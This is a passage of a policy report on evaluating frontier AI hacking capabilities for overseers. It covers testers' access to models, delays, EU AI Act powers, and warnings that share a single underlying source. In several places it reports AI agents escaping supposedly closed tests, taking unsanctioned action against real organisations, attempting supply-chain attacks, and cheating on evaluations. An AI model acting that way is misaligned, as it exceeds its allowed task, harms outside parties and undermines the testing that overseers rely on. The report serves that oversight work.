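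A second tester, Irregular, had used different tasks and found a big improvement in GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, which tests the ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category, Elite.

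Both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Still, the Elite tasks show that some attacks were beyond GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's setup. "Zero Energy" could not show such a limit, because testers can't find one when a model passes every run.

### Testers who need permission

A tester that publishes embarrassing results may worry that it won't get access to the next model. Economists measured how a similar dependence affected pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private firms to audit their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported high pollution could lose the customer.

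*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 factories, run with the state's environmental regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a new auditing system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors at random, rather than letting factories choose, and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians remeasured a random sample of the same pollution sources soon after the auditors. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

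Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

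The comparison with AI has limits. The British government funds UK AISI, so developers don't pay it as factories paid their auditors. It has also published many findings that developers would not like, including that there was cheating in all its cyber evaluations. And a false pollution reading is usually a lie, whereas a tester can honestly miss something a model can do. The Gujarat results show that dependence can severely distort reports, but they don't measure how much it distorts reports on AI.

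The new system also combined several changes, so the experiment can't show which helped most. Repeat measurement would be the easiest to copy for AI. A second tester could rerun a random sample of the first tester's tasks on the same version of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that this requires developers to keep a version available after they replace it. Open-weight models don't have this problem, and UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together without needing to rely on its developer. A central pool of money would be less useful for closed models, because a tester with secure funding still needs to be given access.

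### How the UK institute lost access

Outside testers' access became less certain in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

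The British government played down Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release just a week earlier, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a worrying precedent and said UK AISI had more capacity than CAISI. Campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

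On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, which suggests that withholding a model from the institute was not a one-off. If the official is right, the institute could have tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only because the American review had finished in time.

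Given the reported request, an overseer should worry that a tester can lose access because the developer's government objects, even if the tester has an excellent relationship with the developer. Better contracts between the tester and the developer won't prevent this.

UK AISI has had some early access since then. OpenAI gave it a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a few days before the model launched on the 17th. The institute seems to have less access to Anthropic's models. In October it published new work on Mythos 5, an older model, but late that month its publications list had nothing on Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. The "Zero Energy" results also cover only OpenAI's models, although the institute expects to test other developers' models in future.

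As a result, a supervisor who relied on UK AISI in December knew much more about OpenAI's newest models than about Anthropic's. The missing results are not evidence of lower risk. Gaps like this are most likely to affect the newest models, so a supervisor who judges the frontier by the strongest model in the published results will tend to underestimate it.

### When tests reached real systems

In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web.

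*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Anthropic's review of four incidents found that its models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. ITPro traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to configuration mistakes by Irregular.

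The incidents are only modest evidence of hacking skill, since reusing an exposed password is easy. They are more troubling as evidence that a model may go beyond the limits of its task. UK AISI followed up with simulations and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks reach a target through software or services the target depends on. In October the institute examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack during the August incident.

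UK AISI then tightened security in its testing environment. On 1 October it described the changes and said that work remained. Later that month, American agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance. They urged developers to strengthen sandboxes, the closed environments in which they test models, and recommended independent testing (Johnson 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

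Stricter isolation is necessary, but it can change the test scores. A model that escapes from a test may find the answer somewhere the tester never meant it to look, which makes its score too high. A model in a sealed environment can't look up a manual or download a tool, as a real attacker's model could, so its score may be too low. An overseer comparing results from before and after the summer should therefore ask whether the tester changed the model's internet access and whether someone read the logs of the successful runs.

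### Making access safer

Developers often give security as the reason for restricting testers, and the summer's incidents made that reason harder to dismiss. Hurel and colleagues tried to make the risks specific enough to manage. With funding from Google, they consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, and identified seven risks of letting outsiders test a model:

- someone steals the model
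- someone reconstructs its capabilities
- someone tampers with it
- someone gets around its safeguards
- the tester exposes sensitive information by accident
- someone gets hold of the tester's login details
- the tester's access continues after it should have ended

They then drew up a matrix of these risks against six types of access, ranging from sending queries to using the model's internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. Each combination gets a severity rating, so a developer can match its precautions to what the tester will do. For instance, Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees the probability the model assigns to each word may be able to work out the model's size and design. A developer worried about that could withhold the probabilities and still allow ordinary queries with the safeguards off.

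Most of the precautions are familiar from computer security, such as giving testers only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. Hurel and colleagues say whether the developer, the tester or both should be responsible for each one. They also want the industry to agree on common names for levels of access, set shared standards for secure testing, and update both as threats change.

The proposals would remove some weak excuses for refusing access, but they have an important gap because the seven risks mostly concern harm to the developer or misuse of its model by people. The workshops behind the proposals ended in December 2025. The following summer, the models themselves acted against outsiders during tests, so a tester now also has to show that it can contain the model.

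Few bank supervisors could meet that standard soon, but they may not need to. A supervisor could design a simulated payment network, with the defences it expects of banks, and ask an approved tester to run the model on it. This would let the supervisor choose the task without handling the model. Before the work starts, the supervisor should check that the tester's contract with the developer allows the tester to tell it which model version was tested, the budget and the number of attempts, and to share the logs of failed runs.

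## Access that arrives late, and the powers that could bring it sooner

An overseer that is shut out at first may still get to run the model later. By 10 September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic announced the original Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so ENISA's results would describe a version that was no longer the latest.

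### Three kinds of delay

Sometimes an overseer gets the same model as everyone else, but later. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA's results should be as accurate as they would have been in June, but it lost three months in which it could have warned people. The delay matters little while only defenders have such a model, but more once attackers have something similar. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index.

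An overseer may also get an older or more restricted version of a model. An older version gives a rough lower bound on what the newest can do, but doesn't show how much better the newest is. A restricted version, such as Fable 5, which was Mythos 5 with more restrictions, may fail a task only because it refuses to do it. Both problems make the most advanced models look less dangerous than they are.

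Finally, a study can be out of date by the time it is published. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomised trial from the previous summer. In the trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genes. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

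Such trials are slow because people have to learn and do the laboratory work, and developers keep releasing new models in the meantime. By December 2026 the models in the trial were about a year and a half old. The result is still decent evidence about those models, but an overseer who cites it to show that today's models don't help novices is making an untested claim. One partial remedy is to keep the protocol, laboratory and approvals ready so researchers can repeat the trial quickly with newer models.

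### How ENISA got Mythos 5

Anthropic's first access list, in April 2026, included no EU authority. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, asking that ENISA be given access to the model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

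Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May, and the offer became public around 1 June. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). An ENISA source said nothing was confirmed. Talks over the nature and scope of access then took months, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). He also confirmed that it did not have Mythos 5.1.

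OpenAI moved much faster. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had put its model on general release and Anthropic had not. Still, it suggests that an agency of ENISA's size can start testing quickly once a developer agrees, and that reaching agreement took most of the five months.

The terms of access allow only defensive use. If that rules out asking the model to write exploits, ENISA can't measure the dangerous ability for which the evidence was strongest in Mythos. As The Next Web pointed out, neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration ENISA was testing, so outsiders would not know whether a published score reflected the model's full ability or the effect of its safeguards.

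Even late access lets an overseer check its earlier estimates. Suppose that in April an overseer had written down an estimate of what Mythos Preview could do, based on open-weight models and the system card. Once it got access, it could test the model, measure the size and direction of its error, and correct its estimate for the next model it can't run. The overseer needs to test the same version it made the estimate about, so it should ask the developer to keep that version available and not accept only the latest one.

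### What a delay costs

If a capability doubles every *T* months, then over a delay of *L* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*).

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and an overseer can use that figure for *T*. The table also shows the factors for Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months and the institute's earlier estimate of 8 months.

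| Delay | Doubling every 4.7 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 months | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 5.9 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

The institute's estimate implies that the tasks the best models could handle became about 1.6 times as long during the three months ENISA waited for Mythos 5, and about 2.1 times as long in the five months after the April announcement. If the best model in April could handle tasks that take an expert two hours, the best one in September could handle tasks that take a little over four.

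These factors describe the length of the tasks, so a factor of 2.1 does not mean twice as many successful attacks or twice the damage to banks. They also apply only to hacking, so they can't be used to update the results of the biology trial, where the outcome depended on what people managed to do with their hands.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but developers release models one at a time, so an overseer's evidence stays nearly current between releases and can then fall months behind in a day. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. For an overseer who had been using the best model from one month earlier, the formula gives a factor of only 1.2. If task length jumped as far as Epoch AI's index did, the overseer was eight months of ordinary progress behind, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

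Success at a long attack can also jump while the underlying skill grows smoothly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on "Zero Energy", so an overseer who had tested only that model and multiplied its success rate by 1.6, or any other factor, would have predicted zero for GPT-6 Astra as well.

So the formula is useful mainly as a minimum allowance for delay. The overseer should also review its evidence whenever a developer releases a major model, however recent its last tests were.

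### When another government controls the delay

The US government affects how long these delays last because the leading developers are American. On 2 June 2026 it issued an order on government previews of new models. An authority with a preview can test a model before release, while foreign overseers usually have to wait until release or later.

On 12 June an American export control directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, and even its employees outside the United States could not use them, according to Techzine. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 then returned to general use, but Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations.

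The directive lasted 18 of the roughly 100 days between the offer to ENISA and the confirmation that testing had begun. Most of the delay therefore had other causes, although the continued limit to American organisations may have added to it. The directive also cut off people who already had access. A bank that had built its search for software flaws around Fable 5 would have lost its tool overnight, and a supervisor halfway through a series of tests would have had to stop. An overseer with access should therefore save its logs and results as it goes and run the most important tests first.

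The White House's reported request in September to hold back new models from the UK institute had a similar effect. An overseer can reduce this risk only by having its government negotiate with Washington, or by getting a legal right of access, which would give the developer a reason to resist such requests.

### The EU's legal powers

The EU has such a right in its AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to the most advanced models, those that might cause large-scale harm across the EU, for instance through cyberattacks. Two articles deal with getting evidence from developers. The European Commission's *Article 91* and the European Commission's *Article 92*, from its online edition of the Act, give the details:

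| | Article 91: information | Article 92: evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| When the EU can use it | To check whether a developer complies with the Act, or when the Act's scientific panel needs information for its work | When information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Possible first step | A structured dialogue with the developer | A structured dialogue about internal tests and safeguards |
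| Required consultation | None | The AI Board, which represents the member states |
| What the developer must provide | Its required documentation and any further information needed to check compliance | Access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code |
| What the request must state | Legal basis, purpose, information wanted, deadline and possible fines | Legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines |

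The systemic risk provision in Article 92 is the most useful one for an overseer worried about hacking, because it allows the AI Office to evaluate a model without first showing that the developer's documents were inadequate. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, is a strong reason to begin an evaluation, but the Office does not have to wait for one.

The European Commission can ask for far more access than an ordinary customer has. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access may include everything the developer's own employees have. As written, the rules allow at least the deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe, which no outside tester had reached with a closed model when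 they wrote.

The rules also address some practical problems that outside testers have faced. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see which tests the evaluators run. This power is valuable because a developer that knows the tests could train its next model to do well or badly on them.

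The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider factors including any contracts they had with developers during at least the previous 12 months. The evidence from Gujarat's pollution auditors makes this a sensible precaution, but it may be awkward in practice because the people with the most experience testing frontier models have often gained it by working with developers.

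The rules set no standard deadline for granting access. The Commission chooses one each time, and a developer that gives good reasons can get it extended. Depending on how cautious it is, the Commission could therefore demand a model within days or let the process take as long as ENISA's negotiations did.

### Penalties, and the market ban

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to withholding information or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For developers with a turnover above €500 million, the limit is the 3% figure.

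The penalty for misleading information makes a developer's reply to the Commission more credible than a voluntary statement, but like California's SB 53, the penalty does little about honest mistakes. If a developer withheld a model because of a US directive, it could argue that it had neither intended to break EU law nor been negligent, and a fine would then punish the company for the US government's decision.

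People disagree about whether the Commission can also take a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could not restrict models and could at most impose fines. Four days later, Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's (2026) *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

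The official texts mostly support Regnier. The Commission can request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer for failing to comply. The detailed rules also let the Commission block a model temporarily in urgent cases, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Scannell also doubted that a restriction would matter much if the model remained available on the internet, and that point is harder to dismiss. Taking Mythos 5 off the EU market would not stop a criminal outside the EU from using it against a European bank, but it would take the model away from the bank's defenders.

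### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. A cooperative developer can provide useful information in these dialogues, but they also add a stage before any compulsory access.

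According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU. Some later reports gave the date as 1 September and implied that more than 30 companies had received questions about safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, clarifies that this figure referred to questions about copyright. The security questions went to a smaller group, the developers of the most advanced models.

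The Commission's questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. The answers on outside evaluators could help any overseer decide how much to trust a tester's report, for example by showing whether the tester had a helpful-only version of the model or only the public one.

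The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the developers had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

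*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month. By then the powers had been in force for four months, long enough for task length to grow by a factor of about 1.8 on the UK institute's estimate. The only formal steps reported by that date were requests for information. ENISA's tests came from a voluntary agreement, although they are sometimes presented as an example of the Act at work. The prospect of compulsory access may have helped bring about that agreement, though the Commission has not said so.

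Staffing may be one reason for the slow pace. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Next Web reported that the enforcement team had 36 people when the powers took effect. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Office can also draw on the scientific panel, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as an adviser whose work will include supporting its model testing (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

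A team of 40 could evaluate a few models well, but it could not run the largest tests on every major release from every developer, and it also has to read documents and prepare legal cases. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain and other groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check them. They are right about the weakness, because until the AI Office runs its own evaluations, it will mostly get a better version of the developer's account from its formal requests.

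### Whether the Act reaches a model before release

The best time to evaluate a model is before anyone outside the company can use it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the European Commission can evaluate models at that stage. Some lawyers are less sure, because the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market.

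The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But a model may escape from a test that its developer intended to be closed, as MLex explains. OpenAI disclosed in July that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On a broad reading of the exemption, the Act would not apply to such a model until the developer released it, whatever the model did before then.

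The Commission says that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it will decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, argued that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world.

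Uuk's argument is persuasive for models that have already escaped. It is less help to an overseer that wants to test a model still contained in the developer's systems, because nothing has happened in the real world. If the Commission's broad view of internal use prevails, it could ask for access to such a model. If the courts prefer a narrow view, the EU could not compel access to a model before its release to the first customers.

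A related problem is that overseers have the least certain legal right to test restricted models, which are the ones they most want to test. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so a developer might argue that it does not cover a model offered only to approved American organisations. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to comment when journalists asked in September which of the developers' model versions were available in the EU.

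### Proposals in the United States

Members of Congress have proposed giving the US government stronger powers to test models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of which was law as of 4 December. All three would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department, with the power to block dangerous models.

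The proposals differ in when and how the government would see a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, giving the regulator leverage because the developer could not launch until it cooperated. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could in principle see which tests a developer ran and did not publish. That would remove much of the guesswork about what a developer's silence means, but the proposal is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

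A separate bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September would create a permanent AI Safety Board, also in the Commerce Department. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A daily penalty suits late access better than a single fine at the end of a long case, because each day of delay adds to the penalty. If it applied to withholding a model, a 100-day delay like ENISA's would cost up to $25 million per violation, which is probably too little to change a leading developer's behavior.

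None of these bills would directly help an overseer outside the United States. Mandatory American testing might lengthen the delay abroad if developers withheld each model from foreign testers until the American review finished. It could shorten the delay if the American evaluators shared their results, but foreign overseers would then depend on the US government's willingness to share.

### From an AI regulator to a bank supervisor

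Even if ENISA or the AI Office had early access to a model, the European Central Bank (ECB) would not automatically know what to require of banks. The powers in Articles 91 and 92 belong to the Commission and its AI Office. If the ECB wants an evaluation of how well a model can attack banks, it has to persuade the AI Office that the danger amounts to a systemic risk, or interest the scientific panel in the question.

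The results might also stay confidential. Documents from a formal case can contain a developer's business secrets, which the Commission generally has to protect, and its outside experts must keep what they learn confidential. Details of unpatched flaws are sensitive too. The ECB might therefore receive only a general conclusion, such as "the model poses a high cyber risk", without the facts needed to turn that into a requirement.

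The AI Office and ENISA also have different jobs from a bank supervisor. The AI Office checks whether a developer manages its risks properly, and ENISA deals with cybersecurity across the economy. Suppose ENISA found that Mythos 5 could take over eight of ten simulated company networks. The ECB would want to know whether any of the ten resembled a bank, whether anyone was responding to alarms, and what stopped the model in the other two. If ENISA had not recorded those details during the tests, it could not supply them afterwards. It also could not tell the ECB which banks run the software the model had broken into.

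The remedy is for the supervisor to submit its questions before testing starts. According to Techzine, the Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure test platform due at the end of 2026, which they are developing with the Commission's Joint Research Centre. A simulated payment network would work as well on that platform as with an outside tester, provided the ECB arranged in advance to learn how far each attack got and which defence stopped it. ENISA could report both without revealing how the model works or naming an unpatched flaw. The ECB could then compare the results with its evidence from open-weight models, developers and other testers.

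## Combining sources that may share the same error

By the end of July 2026, several authorities had warned banks in the euro area about frontier models, and their warnings agreed. This agreement would be strong evidence if each authority had relied on a different test. But if they all relied on the same test, any fault in it would affect every warning, and a bank would learn little more from reading all of them than from reading one.

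### The evidence behind the ESRB's note

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its 2026 note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, includes data up to 1 June and became a basis for later European warnings.

Only one of the ESRB's claims about what the models can do comes with a measurement, which is from "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The ESRB reported that the newest models could complete every step, while models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average. This compares the new models' best attempts with the old models' average. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, or 69%, so average performance had roughly doubled.

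An ESRB footnote describes the test in almost the same words the AI Security Institute used in April. It keeps the phrase "we estimate" for the 20 hours a human would need, although the estimate was the institute's. The ESRB left out the main caveats, which were that the simulated network had no defenders and that the attack began with access already gained.

| Claim in the ESRB's note | What it rests on |
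|---|---|
| The newest models can complete a 32-step attack on a company network | UK AISI's tests |
| Models find unknown flaws in all major operating systems | No source given; matches Anthropic's April announcement |
| The developers did not set out to train this skill | No source given; matches Anthropic's account |
| Models can turn a patch into an exploit in well under a day | No source given; Anthropic had described the ability in April |
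| A model trained specifically to find flaws would be even better | The ESRB's inference ("presumably") |
| Attackers will have the advantage in the short to medium term | The ESRB's judgement |
| Three stories of how attacks on the financial system might unfold | Neither tests nor developers; the ESRB labels them hypothetical |

The ESRB acknowledged "limited data on the real-world application" of these models but called the evidence that the models find many serious flaws "broadly consistent and corroborative". Some separate support existed by then, for example from software makers that had used Mythos Preview, but the ESRB cited none of it. A reader therefore can't tell whether "consistent" refers to several investigations or to several accounts of Anthropic's announcement.

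### Where the other warnings lead

The note says the models "are reported to be" highly capable. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) draws on the note but drops this qualification and states as fact that the models can carry out fully automated attacks. It cites no new test that would justify the change.

Other authorities then cited the ESRB's warning. Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told the heads of the euro area's largest banks on 7 July that new models could find flaws and write exploits at unprecedented speed. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), contains no measurements. It refers to the ESRB's warning and to a post by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, and an annex lists 13 guidance documents. Five of these come from British bodies that work with UK AISI, and a sixth comes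 from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain.

The ESAs, the three EU authorities that coordinate national supervisors of banks, insurers and markets, published *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) on 31 July. It cites the ESRB's note and warning, Buch's letter, recommendations from ENISA and a post by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

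The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, even when non-experts used it. The IMF's warning then became a separate record in a database of AI incidents and hazards, under the title *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Threaten Global Financial Stability* (OECD, 2026). Anyone who treated that record as further evidence would be counting Anthropic's claim again.

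A longer IMF paper followed in June. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) combine Anthropic's scores with UK AISI's result, and list the British evaluation in an annex headed "Key Anthropic Documents". They also give Mythos Preview's score on the Firefox exploit test as 84%, but the model produced working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72%. The score reaches 84% only if the 29 partial successes count too. They sensibly warn supervisors not to rely too heavily on benchmark scores or developers' certifications.

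Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, used the same two sources with more care in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Bailey (2026) cited UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 and wrote that Anthropic "claimed" to have identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. He kept the caveat that success in a simulation does not by itself show that a model can reliably attack well-defended targets. Two months earlier, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had jointly stated, without citing a source, that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve.

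Even agreement between a security agency and a testing institute may be weaker evidence than it seems. UK Finance, a trade body, said a Five Eyes statement about how soon these capabilities would spread was consistent with UK AISI's evidence. But UK AISI works with the NCSC, one of the agencies behind that statement, so the two may agree because they share results.

The authorities may have known more than they published. Bailey wrote that the Bank had also drawn on confidential information from the firms it supervises. That is a reason to give the Bank's judgement some extra weight, but an outsider can't tell how much, because those firms' confidential views of Mythos Preview may also come from Anthropic's announcement.

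### Evidence from separate tests

CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* repeats many figures from developers and security companies, and wrongly describes Mythos Preview as focused on cybersecurity. But it also reports an experiment that CERT-EU ran before the Mythos announcement. Staff built a team of AI agents from publicly available models to examine a program's source code, attack a running copy and propose repairs. The agents consistently found real, exploitable flaws in software that organisations were using. This shows that publicly available models could already do useful attack work, although CERT-EU published no success rate that would show how good they were. A fault in UK AISI's ranges could not have affected this result.

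METR's estimates provide a partial check on the speed of progress. UK AISI calculated from METR's results that the length of software tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. This agreement is reassuring because the two sets of tasks differ, but both organisations tested many of the same models, and writing software is a different skill from attacking it.

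RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges. The trial measured how much AI helped those below expert level. UK AISI commissioned it. Sharing a sponsor matters less here than sharing a test network would, because the participants faced separate challenges. The trial ended in January 2026, so it can't confirm anything about Mythos Preview.

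Records of real attacks provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another. CrowdStrike is independent of both Anthropic and UK AISI, although it sells protection against such attacks. Adrian and colleagues also note that most of the intruders moved through authorised routes and used no malicious software, so the figure helps in judging how fast a bank must respond but is weak evidence of how well a model writes exploits.

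Open disagreement between sources can also be informative. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, said the new hacking skills followed a long-standing trend, while UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its trend. Epoch AI's index also put Mythos Preview ahead of trend, so the evidence favours UK AISI's finding, at least for that model.

### Counting one test twice

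Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can breach a well-defended bank unaided. It then reads a report that would be four times as likely to appear if this were true as if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by four gives even odds, or 50%.

Now a second authority publishes a report with the same conclusion. If the report comes from a separate test of equal strength, the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 80%. But if the second authority only repeats the first test's result, it would have written the same thing whether or not the model can breach the bank. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability should stay at 50%.

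The mistake grows quickly with each added source. An overseer that treated the ESRB's note, the ESRB's warning, Buch's letter and the ESAs' statement as four independent reports of this strength would arrive at a probability above 98%. Even the factor of four is generous for the July evidence, because a model could do well in a network without defenders and still fail against a well-defended bank.

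Running a test again is better than repeating a report, but it doesn't help much if the test itself is faulty. Suppose a model that can breach the bank always passes, while one that can't passes 25% of the time. Most of that 25% comes from a one-in-five chance that the simulated network has a fault that lets any model through, like a more serious version of the router error in "Zero Energy", and the rest comes from luck. One pass raises the probability that the model can breach the bank from 20% to 50%, as before. A second tester's pass on the same network raises it only to 55%, because a fault would explain both passes. Further passes on that network can't raise it above 56%. If the second pass came from a separately built network instead, the probability would rise to 80%.

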